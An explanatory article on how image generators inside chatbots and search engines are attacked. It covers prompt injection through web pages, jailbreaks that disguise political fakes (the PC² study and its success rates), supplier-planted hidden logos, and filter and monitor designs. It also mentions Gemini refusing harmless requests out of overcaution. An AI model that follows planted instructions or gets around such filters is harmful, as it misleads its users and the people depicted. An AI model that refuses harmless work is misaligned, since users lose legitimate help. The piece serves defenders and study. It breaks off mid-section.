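# Prompt injection and image generators in chatbots and search engines

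## How does an image generator work inside a chatbot or search engine?

An image generator is a computer model that turns a text description, usually called a prompt, into a new image, sometimes using an input picture as well. Many people now use image generators through a chatbot or a search engine that answers in conversation. There, the user's messages go first to a large language model, which can hold a conversation because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This chat model reads the messages, sometimes searches the web, and writes the image prompt that the generator receives. Users of OpenAI's products make about 4 billion images a week by the company's own count, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

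Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in the text that a language model reads, and the model follows them although its operator never meant it to. A standalone image generator has no conversation or operator instructions, so such an attack has little to take over. A generator operated through a chat model is more exposed, because whoever influences the chat model also influences the pictures.

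### From message to picture

Suppose the organiser of a village fair asks a chatbot for a poster with a brass band, a cake stall and the date of the fair.

The chat model receives the organiser's message together with instructions from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot. These instructions, called the system prompt, come before the message in the same stretch of text, and the organiser normally never sees them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* printed the system prompt that ChatGPT used for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator. Under its rules, the chat model first translated every request in another language into English, so an organiser who wrote in Welsh would have got a poster made from an English prompt.

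The chat model next determines whether the message needs an image. If so, the model calls the generator as a "tool", a separate program that it can start by writing a request in a fixed format. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, developer documentation from August 2026, the company's chat model, Grok, determines when to call the generator, writes the image prompt and picks the picture's proportions. Grok can also make several calls for one request, generating an image and then editing it before the user sees anything.

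The chatbot may search the web before the image is generated. For example, the organiser might have forgotten the opening time and asked the chatbot to take it from the fair's website. Using live search results as material for an answer or an image is called search grounding. In a similar example from xAI, Grok looks up the winner of the latest football World Cup, answers the factual question with citations, and then uses what it found to write a prompt for a celebratory poster. The search results are added to the text the chat model is working from, alongside the operator's instructions and the user's message, so content from a stranger's web page becomes part of the material for the picture.

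The chat model then writes the image prompt. It might expand the organiser's dozen words into a paragraph describing a sunlit green, musicians in red jackets and a striped awning over the cakes, with the fair's name and date included as text for the generator to draw.

An input filter checks the request before the system makes an image, and an output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which reports on that model's risks and safeguards, describes both stages. Classifiers, which are models that sort material into permitted and forbidden, block requests that violate the content rules before they reach the generator. A monitor then examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and can stop the process there. The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. It is a fairly large model that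 handles both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the content rules.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a slightly different arrangement for the next version. Language models carry out the early policy check, and a further step analyses the input picture and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. Analysing them together helps because a photograph of a mayor is harmless on its own, and so is a request to remove the clothes from a shop mannequin, but the same request applied to the mayor's photograph is harmful. Such filters can miss harmful requests or block innocent ones, and how often they do so has to be measured.

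The fair poster breaks no rule, so it appears in the chat. The organiser can ask for a darker sky, and the system will edit that picture because it carries material from earlier turns into the next request (session memory).

### Two designs for the generator

An image generator learns from captioned images. In the diffusion method, which DALL·E 3 used, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to each training image, and the model learns to predict that noise, using the caption as a guide. Once the model can predict the noise, it can also remove it. To make the fair poster, the system starts with an image of pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt, until the image shows a brass band on a green. An autoregressive model instead builds the image from small pieces in sequence, predicting each one from the prompt and the pieces already in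 place, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The choice of method matters less for security than whether the generator is separate from the chat model or built into it. In ChatGPT in 2023, GPT-4 wrote a text prompt and sent it to DALL·E 3, a separate model that drew the picture without access to the conversation. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced another design with GPT-4o, a chat model that also handled sound and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the chat model, so that it can use everything the model knows. DALL·E was a diffusion model, while the new system was autoregressive, and OpenAI (2025) warned that this difference brought new capabilities and, with them, new risks. For instance, the new system could transform input images and reliably put text into a picture.

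A separate generator is easier to inspect because anything from the conversation has to reach it through a prompt, which a filter can check and an engineer can log. A native model can draw directly on the whole conversation and on uploaded pictures, so checking one sentence of text covers less of what shaped the image.

The two designs have since become more alike, at least in what OpenAI sells to developers. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page written around the chat model GPT-5.5, states that a model from the GPT Image series always produces the picture, whichever chat model the developer picks. A later guide of the same title, from September 2026, pairs GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship chat model, with an image model that the developer names separately. The chat model is thus again passing a prompt to a separate image model, and that prompt can be read. But the prompt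 can be accompanied by images, either uploaded or from earlier in the conversation, which is presumably why OpenAI's monitor examines image inputs as well as text.

### Who writes the image prompt

Prompt rewriting is the step in which the chat model expands, softens or otherwise changes the user's request before the system makes an image. In an example on OpenAI's page on GPT-5.5, a developer asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal is wearing the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. These additions are harmless, but the same step could just as easily add a flag, a skin colour or a particular brand.

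DALL·E 3 is the best-documented early case. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several purposes for having GPT-4 rewrite users' requests. GPT-4 added detail to vague requests because detailed prompts produced better pictures. It also enforced rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. Tests with early users had shown that the generator tended by default to produce people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe people more specifically and in more varied ways.

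OpenAI acknowledged that automatic changes "may alter the meaning of the prompt" and may carry biases of their own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to non-human things. Added words could also change parts of the image they did not describe. One test prompt specified the ethnicity of a guitarist but not of the violinist next to him. When the word was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, while "African" had no such effect.

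The same document describes how OpenAI chose to implement the rules on describing people. OpenAI scored several arrangements against its own idea of good behaviour, on a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them with each other. Tuning the operator's instructions to the chat model raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second step to the tuned version, in which a language model rewrote the prompt again, raised the score to 75.3 with GPT-4 and to 77.1 with GPT-3.5, a smaller model that had been given further training.

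After weighing quality against speed and user experience, OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, which had tuned instructions and no second step. The rules were therefore sentences in the system prompt, part of the same stream of text as the user's message. Such rules take little effort to add and are easy to change, but they are exactly the kind that prompt injection attacks.

In early February 2024, Google let Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini, make images with Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes Imagen 2 as a diffusion-based model. Within three weeks of the launch, users were circulating pictures of historical scenes in which the people plainly did not fit the period. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images were "inaccurate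 or even offensive" and explained what had gone wrong. By then Google had already paused the generation of pictures of people.

Many users blamed the failure on hidden additions to their prompts. They believed Gemini had added words about ethnicity and gender before sending the prompts to Imagen 2. Raghavan's explanation is less specific. Businessworld quotes him as saying that "our tuning to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people" did not allow for cases that should clearly not show a range. "Tuning" could mean instructions to the chat model, as in ChatGPT, or further training of either model, so his statement is consistent with hidden additions but doesn't confirm them. He also said the model had become far too cautious and refused quite harmless requests. Either way, users got results they had not asked for, a milder form of which OpenAI had described the previous October.

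Rewriting therefore means that several parties contribute to the image prompt. The user makes a request, the operator sets standing rules, and the chat model adds its own details, which vary from one attempt to the next. Microsoft, which offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, told developers that rewriting was always on and that a single request might lead to many variants. When the system runs a search, the writers of web pages contribute too. Whoever built the rewriting model can also influence the prompt. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) which the agency extended to image generators in January 2025, points out that a tampered model could add one company's brand name to every prompt, which would make the brand appear in the pictures.

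This makes it hard to tell from the picture alone what caused an error. If the fair poster shows the wrong date, the organiser may have mistyped it, the chat model may have invented it, or the website may have been wrong. Developers can check the rewritten prompt, which both OpenAI and xAI return along with the image.

### Jailbreaks and injections

The name "injection" comes from an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types code into a form and the database runs it as a command. Language models are vulnerable to a similar attack because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text.

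A jailbreak is a request worded to make a system produce what its rules forbid. In an example from the BSI guide, a user gives an innocent-sounding pretext to get a picture of a health minister smoking, for use in a false news story. Direct prompt injection is text typed by the user that overrides the operator's instructions to the model. If the operator of the poster service had told its chat model to keep real brands out of pictures, user text that made the model stop following that instruction would be a direct injection, even if including the brand harmed no one.

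Many authors use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Alt and colleagues use "jailbreaking" for getting past behaviour that developers trained into the model, and "prompt injection" for getting past rules that exist only as written instructions. They still treat both under a single heading, which is reasonable because a user faced with a refusal rarely knows which kind of safeguard produced it, and the same wording may defeat both.

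In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a page, file or picture that the system reads while serving someone else. The fair's website might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any chat model reading the page to put a betting company's logo on whatever it draws. The organiser would then be the victim. If the page gave a false date but no instruction, planting it would count as retrieval poisoning instead, and a defence that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

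According to the BSI's guide, applications that offer an image generator often process the user's text with a language model first. The operator adds instructions at this step, some to enrich the description and some to enforce safety rules. The language model cannot distinguish these instructions from the user's input, so the user's words can override the rules. The guide therefore concludes that such generators are "similarly vulnerable to prompt injections as LLMs".

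This argument seems right about the chat model's part of the work, since some of DALL·E 3's rules were sentences in a system prompt. But it is based on how the system is built, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed. "Similarly vulnerable" may also be too strong for a whole product. In OpenAI's current arrangement, an image prompt produced by a successful injection would still have to pass a monitor that inspects both the prompt and the picture, regardless of what happened to the operator's instructions. The monitor is also a model that reads text, so it could be misled too, but an attacker would then need to mislead two models with different jobs.

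The BSI guide treats indirect injection more narrowly than direct injection, marking it as relevant only to language models. That is correct for an image generator in isolation, because a diffusion model that turns a prompt into a picture never opens a web page. The classification fits chatbots and search engines less well. The guide also says the risk arises whenever outside data can become part of a language model's input, which happens when Grok searches the web and then writes a poster prompt from what it found. The BSI's reasoning about direct injection therefore applies here too, and a hidden instruction that reaches the chat model can affect the picture.

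### The products in late 2026

ChatGPT combines all three functions. In April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 added live web search to image making through a "thinking mode", which can also reason about a basic request and make several images from one prompt. OpenAI trained this mode to rewrite requests for forbidden content into permitted versions where it can, so that fewer bad images reach the output filter.

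OpenAI then released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 to every subscription tier, in ChatGPT, its programming assistant Codex, and the API through which other companies build the models into their products. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the system can now keep reference pictures, so users need not upload them again for each new image. Mediasat describes a new developer setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. Both changes add inputs or steps between the user's prompt and the finished image. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for this version, covering its safeguards and the marking of its images.

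Developers can give xAI's Grok 4.7 access to web search, search of the social network X and the Grok Imagine image model in a single request, and Grok passes each tool's results to the next. Posts on X are an especially easy route for prompt injection, since anyone with an account can write one.

Google's current image models are called Nano Banana. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies the 2026 model as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which puts it in the same family as Google's chat models. In February 2024, Google's chatbot used Imagen 2 instead, and Google, as Thurrott quotes it, still described the Gemini app as a product separate from Search.

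Most of these models can also be reached directly. OpenAI and xAI both let developers send a finished prompt straight to the image model, with no chat model to interpret it and no surrounding conversation. Testers can learn a good deal about the generator and its filters this way, but they miss the stage where injection takes place. In 2023, outside testers tried DALL·E 3 both directly and through ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that the two routes sometimes had different safeguards, so the same test could give different results.

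## Who are the attackers, what do they control and whom do they harm?

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they could do to it. It covers the attackers' goal, their access, their knowledge of the system, and the money and effort available to them, as well as the asset to be protected and the victim. Calling an image product "secure" means little without one, since a filter that stops a teenager with a free account may do nothing against the company that built the generator.

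*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four capabilities that an attacker on a generative model may have. Query access lets an attacker send requests and see the responses. Resource control lets them change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Model control lets them change the model's learned parameters, and training data control lets them alter the examples it learns from. An attacker who has one capability often lacks the others, so the people who attack image products fall into fairly distinct groups.

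### A user attacks the provider's rules

Suppose a user wants a realistic picture of a mayor taking an envelope of cash, to post a few days before an election. The chatbot's rules forbid such a picture, so the user rewords the request until the system complies.

The user wants to deceive the public. They need only query access, which comes with an ordinary account, and can start without knowing how the product works. The attack may take an evening of trial and error. If it gets around the provider's rule, it can damage the mayor's reputation and mislead voters about events. The victims are the mayor and everyone who believes the image, none of whom took part in the conversation.

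Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of attacker when they test ChatGPT in *PC²*. The attacker wants politically sensitive pictures for disinformation or propaganda, and uses the same web page as everyone else, with no special equipment.

Security writers disagree about whether this counts as an attack on the AI system. Alt and colleagues classify making fake pictures as "misuse", because the model is doing what its developers built it to do, and they don't count misuse as an attack in the sense of IT security. But they do count getting past a safeguard as an attack, so the case of the user with the envelope picture is both misuse and an attack. Vassilev and colleagues have a single category for it, "misuse enablement", which covers deliberately circumventing technical restrictions set by the system's owner.

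That category leaves out the user who gets the false picture just by asking for it, without circumventing anything. The mayor is harmed just as much. The provider also cannot see the user's intent, because a satirist and a forger might type the same sentence.

### A third party plants content

The organiser of a village fair might ask a chatbot for a poster and tell it to look up the opening time on the fair's website. An attacker who can alter the website could hide an instruction in it (indirect prompt injection) or change the time (retrieval poisoning).

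This attacker has resource control. They only need to be able to write somewhere that the system will read, and don't need an account with the chatbot or any contact with the organiser. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection, contrasts it with earlier attacks, in which people mostly manipulated their own session with a model. The paper also points out that the attack takes less technical skill and money than most attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either, because a planted instruction can affect whoever happens to search.

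The attacker might want free advertising, a smear or sabotage. The attack threatens the match between what the user asked for and what the user received. Vassilev and colleagues call the loss of this match an integrity violation, in which the system works against its intended purpose and produces what the attacker wants, and the attacker profits from people's trust in it. The attack harms the organiser first, then the families who turn up at the wrong time.

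In January 2025, Alt and colleagues accepted that indirect injection could in principle affect image generators, but they knew of no realistic scenario in which the resulting picture did harm. OpenAI launched its search-connected image mode later, in April 2026, so their judgement is weak evidence about current products.

### A supplier alters its own pictures

The attacker may also be the company or person who provides the generator. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) studies two such providers. One runs a cheap or free image website and can change both the customer's prompt and the finished picture before delivering it. The other tampers with a generator and uploads it to a public model platform, but has no further control once somebody downloads it.

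In both versions the customer receives a normal-looking picture that contains a logo too faint to see. The customer then asks a reputable editing model to change the picture, perhaps by giving the woman in the portrait a handbag. The model detects the faint logo and draws a handbag of that brand.

Sun and colleagues tried this with six logos, including two they had designed themselves. With the dishonest website, the logo became visible in 44.4% of edited pictures on average. The rate was 52.3% with Google's Gemini and 36.5% with OpenAI's GPT Image, compared with 2.7% for edits of pictures without a hidden logo. With the downloaded generator, the average was 32.2%. Sun and colleagues chose editing requests to suit each logo, so an average customer would see the effect less often. In a preliminary trial, a car maker's logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the request was to add a car and in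 4% when it was to add a bag.

The goal in these experiments was advertising, although Sun and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same route for something worse. The supplier knows everything about its own generator and needs no knowledge of the editor or access to it. It needs a larger budget than a user with a chat window. Sun and colleagues ran their imitation website on a server with four professional graphics cards. The attack again compromises the integrity of the picture, and it harms the customer and anyone who later edits a copy found online.

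The customer would struggle to work out what happened, because the first picture looked fine and the logo appeared only after an honest company's model edited it. Running the generator on one's own computer, which many people consider safer, does not help if the download was already bad. Alt and colleagues add that a flaw can be hard to trace to its author because models pass through so many people and firms. They advise buyers to ask where a model's training data and software components came from and how the supplier secured them.

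### Nobody attacks

An ordinary request can produce a harmful picture without any attacker. Such a case has no attacker's goal, access, knowledge or budget to describe, but it still has victims and an asset at risk, the accuracy of the picture. For example, many of the people who received inaccurate historical scenes from Gemini in February 2024 had asked for nothing unusual.

Alt and colleagues describe several ways a generated picture can be wrong without an attacker. A generator may draw a building as it stood when training ended, even if an earthquake has since destroyed it. A language model may also read an ordinary sentence on a web page as an instruction. If a fair's website tells visitors to bring their own chairs, the chat model might fill a poster for the fair with chairs. People tend to accept realistic pictures without checking them, which makes such errors more harmful.

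Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave accidental failures such as inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks, but anyone who measures attacks has to measure accidents too. The 2.7% in the logo experiment is an accident rate, because the editor added the brand to those pictures although nobody had hidden it there. Sun and colleagues needed that figure to show how much of the effect came from the supplier.

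The four cases differ in where the trouble enters and in who is able to notice it.

| Case | Entry point | Required access | Victim | Who could notice | Component best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user attacks the provider's rules | The chat window | An ordinary account | The person shown and the public | The provider; later, viewers who know the facts | The input and output filters |
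| A third party plants content | A page, file or picture that the system reads | Control of that material, with no access to the product | The user, then the user's audience | The user, if the picture departs visibly from the request | The step that passes outside content to the chat model |
| A supplier alters its pictures | The generator, or a picture it has already made | Control of the service or of the published model | The customer and later editors of the picture | Hardly anyone before the next edit | A check on the supplier, or a cleaning step before editing |
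| Nobody attacks | An ordinary request | None | The user, the people shown and viewers | Anyone who knows the subject well | Prompt rewriting and the handling of search results |

The last column is a judgement about where a defence would help most, though no single component is sufficient. Some evidence supports the cleaning step. Sun and colleagues built one that redraws the picture's background before the picture reaches the editor, and they report average success rates of 87.4% against the dishonest website and 92.3% against the tampered download.

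### What an outsider can see

Researchers call attackers white-box, black-box or gray-box, depending on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and has to learn from the system's responses. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the model's design but not its learned parameters.

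For a chatbot that makes pictures, the black-box attacker sees either a refusal or an image. Choi and colleagues specify that their attacker cannot see the filters' logic, the system's intermediate decisions or the reasons for a refusal. They consider this setting realistic because the public web pages are free or cheap, while access through the developer interface often requires a company to verify its identity. Vassilev and colleagues likewise call black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they use only what the system offers to everyone.

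Most studies of commercial products assume black-box access for these reasons, and also because the large providers do not publish the models behind their image products.

The assumption makes weaknesses harder to repair. A refusal could come from the chat model, the input filter or the output filter, and these may look alike from outside. When a forbidden picture appears, every safeguard on its path has failed, but the tester cannot tell which came closest to working. The provider can also change any part without notice. Choi and colleagues ran their tests in November 2025, before OpenAI released Images 2.0, so their results describe a product that has since changed.

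Some outside attackers see more than a pure black-box attacker would. Vassilev and colleagues note that query access varies in how much the attacker can adjust and how much the system returns. Developers who receive the rewritten image prompt can see how the chat model changed their request. Readers of DALL·E 3's leaked system prompt knew some of the rules word for word. By contrast, someone who plants content on a website sees less than an ordinary user, because the picture goes to another person. They can test the attack on their own account but may never learn whether it worked on anyone else.

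A product that withstands black-box testing is therefore not necessarily safe. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

### Suspect or victim

When a user attacks the provider's rules, the provider has reason to distrust the user. It can check the request, refuse it, and suspend the account if the user keeps trying. It also has reason to say little about why it refused, because each explanation helps the user word the next attempt. The harm is the forbidden picture itself, so an output filter that recognises the mayor and the envelope can block it however the user phrased the request.

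None of this protects the organiser of the fair. A poster with a betting company's logo or the wrong opening time breaks no content rule, so an output filter that looks for forbidden pictures would let it through. The filter could detect the fault only by comparing the picture with the original request. Even then it would miss a wrong opening time, because the organiser had asked the chatbot to look up the time and the request didn't include it.

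A defence for the organiser has to separate instructions from the material that the chat model reads, so that the model can take a time from a web page without following any instructions there. The chatbot should also show the image prompt and name the page that supplied the time, so that the organiser could catch the error. The same details would help the person who wants the mayor's picture, so a provider has to decide what to show to whom.

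A provider can add to the harm by suspecting the victim instead of the attacker. If a planted instruction steered the chat model towards something forbidden, the filter would refuse the organiser's poster and the provider's records would show a violation on the organiser's account. *Not what you've signed up for* describes attackers who trick people into copying text that contains an instruction and pasting it into a chatbot. To the provider, the tricked user appears to have typed the attack.

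### Is the user's attack "prompt injection"?

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In his definition, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, so there is no injection unless the two have been joined. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they were talking about jailbreaking. Many people would say that the user who got the mayor's picture had used prompt injection, which is the usage Willison objects to.

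Some writers have switched to the narrow usage. Schulhoff (2024), for example, wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, on the teaching site Learn Prompting, that he had regarded jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

Large reference works nevertheless use "prompt injection" broadly. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of serious software weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. In the index of Vassilev and colleagues, prompt injection is the only attack listed under misuse. Pillar Security acknowledges that there is a good reason for the broad usage, since both attacks manipulate a model through carefully written input and a single category keeps the catalogue simple.

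Under Willison's test, whether an attack on an image product is prompt injection depends on the product's design. A user who got ChatGPT to ignore the DALL·E 3 rules in its system prompt was exploiting the joined text that Willison describes, so "prompt injection" was correct. A developer who sends a finished prompt straight to an image model, with no operator's text around it, has nothing to inject into. A user who gets a request past a separate filter has evaded a classifier rather than overridden an instruction. That doesn't quite fit Willison's definition of jailbreaking either, because the filter is outside the model.

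"Jailbreak" is the better default term for an attack by the user because an outsider can see that the system produced something its rules forbid. Calling it "direct prompt injection" makes a claim about how the attack worked, which requires evidence that the rule was in the operator's written instructions. Both terms can apply to the same request.

The choice of name matters most to people who buy defences. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, warns that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. A company that runs a poster service might buy a tool that searches web pages for hidden commands, but the tool would not stop a customer who asks for a picture of the mayor and the envelope.

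## Why can a single prompt get past the safety filters?

The input filter and the image generator process the same prompt separately. A jailbreak is worded so that the filter classifies it as harmless but the generator can still produce what the user wants, such as a fake picture of a mayor taking an envelope of cash.

### Two readings of the same text

The filter and the generator can treat the same text differently because they do different jobs. Choi and colleagues describe the input filters of commercial products as a combination of word lists, which block particular terms, and language models, which are meant to recognise a forbidden intention however the user words it. Both either accept or reject the prompt. The generator, however, has to produce a picture from almost any description, and its developers want it to handle clumsy, unusual and incomplete ones. It can therefore often produce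 the intended scene from wording that the filter has never had to classify.

The safety filter and the image generator also handle ambiguous requests differently. A provider that blocked every ambiguous request would block many innocent ones, so it has to let some through. The generator then draws the most likely interpretation of the request.

Choi and colleagues illustrated the gap by using a language model to convert requests into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning, and plotting the result in two dimensions. The plain versions of some forbidden requests clustered in one region, far from the disguised versions, even though the generator could still draw the intended scenes from the disguised ones. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers chose the language model themselves and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's filters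 measure similarity the same way.

Sometimes the request doesn't mention the forbidden content. Researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, altered a popular joke prompt and got gory and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT without specifying any subject. Mindgard's founder called it "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline. OpenAI added safeguards against the prompt, but the researchers said small changes still got around them. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that the jailbreak also worked on Grok.

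The Mindgard case differs from a disguised request because the generator supplied the gore, so even a filter that interpreted the prompt correctly might have passed it. Only a check on the finished picture could reliably catch this, and in these cases that check failed too. The reports show that the failure happened, but they don't include a success rate, so it's unclear how often it happens.

A more capable generator could make the mismatch worse, since it may understand wording that its predecessor would have misinterpreted. In October 2026, the security company White Circle found the newest image models from OpenAI and Google easier to push into producing forbidden nudity than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which draws on Ars Technica. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the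 success rate of these attempts rose from 3.3% to 7.8% for OpenAI and from 9.5% to 20.7% for Google.

### What the attacker has to preserve

A prompt can easily pass the filter if the user doesn't care what image it produces. A request for a man in a suit holding an envelope will probably pass, but the image will show a stranger holding what looks like ordinary mail. An attacker needs a prompt that passes the filter and still produces a recognisable image of a particular mayor taking a bribe.

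These two constraints conflict because the filter and the generator rely on the same clues. Every detail that helps the generator draw the mayor can also help the filter identify her. If the attacker removes details, the filter is less likely to refuse the prompt, but the generator has less to draw from.

An older attack failed in two ways when Choi and colleagues tried it on ChatGPT. Vague descriptions passed the filter but produced a picture of an anonymous person with no political significance. If the descriptions were specific enough to identify the politician, the filter combined the details, detected the identity and blocked the request.

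They then ran three earlier attacks on 121 requests that each combined a public figure with a sensitive object or gesture. All three attacks replace or break up the sensitive parts of a request. Their success rates were 0%, 4.96% and 8.26%. The attack that never succeeded removed the politicians' identities altogether, so it could pass the filter without producing the intended picture.

The comparison shows that a method can defeat a filter and still fail at making political fakes. It is a little unfair to the older attacks, whose designers mostly wanted sexual or violent pictures, which don't need to show a recognizable person.

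In a further test of the trade-off, Choi and colleagues used 60 samples and varied how closely the disguised text kept to the original meaning, in four steps. Through the GPT-4o interface, the loosest version succeeded in 73.33% of cases, the closest in 68.33%, and a version in between did best at 86.67%. The loosest version often produced irrelevant pictures, while the closest often led to a refusal.

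The most effective setting for an attacker differed between chat models. It was looser for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and the choice mattered less for GPT-5.1. An attacker therefore can't assume that a disguise that works on one model will work equally well on the next. Providers have a similar problem, since a filter that performs well against one disguise may do badly against a slightly different one.

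### Why political pictures are a hard case

Nudity and gore are visible in the picture itself, so an output filter can learn what bare skin or spattered blood looks like. A naked body breaks the rules whether or not anyone recognises the person.

A false political picture may be harmful even when nothing in it is harmful on its own, because the harm lies in the relation between a recognisable person and an act or object. A picture of a politician waving a national flag is ordinary, but one of the same politician waving al-Qaeda's flag is inflammatory. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* makes the same point about a leader and a symbol, which may each seem harmless until somebody puts them together.

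A word list is poorly suited to blocking a picture that suggests bribery, such as one of a mayor accepting an envelope. Blocking the mayor's name would also prevent a picture of her opening a library, and blocking "envelope" would mostly stop harmless requests. The filter has to identify the person and the act, then assess what the combination would suggest to a viewer.

That judgement can require a lot of knowledge about the world. Some of the requests that Choi and colleagues wrote ask for a picture of a politician holding a slogan about Crimea or Kashmir. The slogan may be official policy in one country and an outrage in another. Whether the picture misrepresents the politician depends on what they have actually said, which the picture doesn't show.

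The output filter has the same problem when it checks the finished picture. One open-source image checker described a politician giving a Nazi salute as a person in a suit waving a hand, and passed the picture as safe. The description was accurate but left out who the person was and what the gesture meant, which were the only reasons to block the picture.

### The PC² experiment

Choi and colleagues built their attack, PC², for this kind of picture and presented it at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. They wrote 240 requests in English about 36 public figures, with an emphasis on presidents and ministers in office. Of these requests, 121 were about objects and gestures, and 119 asked for a political slogan to appear in the picture, for example on a placard or in a guest book.

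The researchers sent the requests through three versions of ChatGPT's web interface, which used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as their chat models. All three used the same image generator, gpt-image-1, and all three blocked every one of the 240 plain requests.

After PC² disguised 240 test prompts, GPT-4o produced the forbidden picture for 86.25% of them, GPT-5 for 68.33% and GPT-5.1 for 76.25%. The attacks succeeded because the filters judge political content unevenly across languages.

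An attack counted as successful only if the system produced a picture, the picture kept the politically sensitive meaning of the original request, and the intended person was recognisable. Five people judged the pictures by eye after practising on 40 other pictures. On the second half of the practice set, they reached an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the main test they divided the pictures among themselves, so the reported success rates depend on one person's judgement of each picture.

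Since all three interfaces used the same generator, the differences between them probably come largely from the chat models and the checks around them. GPT-5.1, the newest chat model, let more requests through than GPT-5. For slogans, the attack succeeded in 50.42% of cases with GPT-5, the strictest of the three, compared with 78.99% with GPT-5.1 and 84.87% with GPT-4o.

Requests got past the filters for politicians from every G7 country. The lowest rate for any country was 45.5%, for French politicians with GPT-5. The country with the highest rate differed by model: Japan for GPT-4o (91.7%), Canada for GPT-5 (77.3%) and the United Kingdom for GPT-5.1 (88.5%). Each country had only 22 to 48 requests, so the ranking means little.

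These rates apply to a prepared attacker. The researchers tuned PC² on GPT-4o and chose its settings separately for each chat model. When they made the main choice in the disguise at random, the success rate fell to between 25% and 32%. That is still high for a system that had refused all the plain requests, but someone who just experiments with the wording is unlikely to match the headline figure.

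Some successes took more than one prompt. Sometimes the chat model responded to the disguised request with several interpretations and asked which one to draw. If it had not mentioned a rule violation, the researchers told it in the same session to go ahead with one of its suggestions, and it usually did. The paper does not report how many successes needed this second message, so the success rate for single prompts alone could be somewhat lower.

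The age of the products is a bigger limitation. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-5 interface that the researchers tested in November 2025 and has replaced gpt-image-1, so the 86% figure is not an estimate of how often the attack would work on ChatGPT today. ChatGPT may no longer block every plain request either. The fact-checking organisation NewsGuard got 16 of 20 false pictures of US candidates from ChatGPT Images 2.5 with plain requests, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026).

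The main test also covered only OpenAI's products. The researchers could not run the full comparison on two other commercial generators, because Midjourney did not support 17 of the 36 public figures and Google's Nano Banana did not support 14. They also tested Nano Banana Pro, which supported all 36. It produced pictures for 76.67% of the plain requests and 85.42% of the disguised ones. For slogans, the rate was 87.39% with or without the disguise. The disguise could not raise these rates much because the filter already let most plain requests through.

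The experiment is strong evidence that a filter can refuse every obvious version of a request and still miss most of the disguised ones. A provider that tests its filter only with plain English requests could easily get a perfect score and wrongly conclude that the filter is secure. Choi and colleagues also tested defences, which reduced the success rate considerably but not to zero.

### When words on a sign change the scene

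PC² disguises the forbidden part of a request. Image generators can now draw legible words, which creates a second weakness even when the whole request is in plain English.

Suppose the organiser of a village fair asks an image generator for a poster with a brass band on a green and a banner that reads "Bring your dog". The generator writes the banner correctly but also adds an unrequested spaniel next to the trombones.

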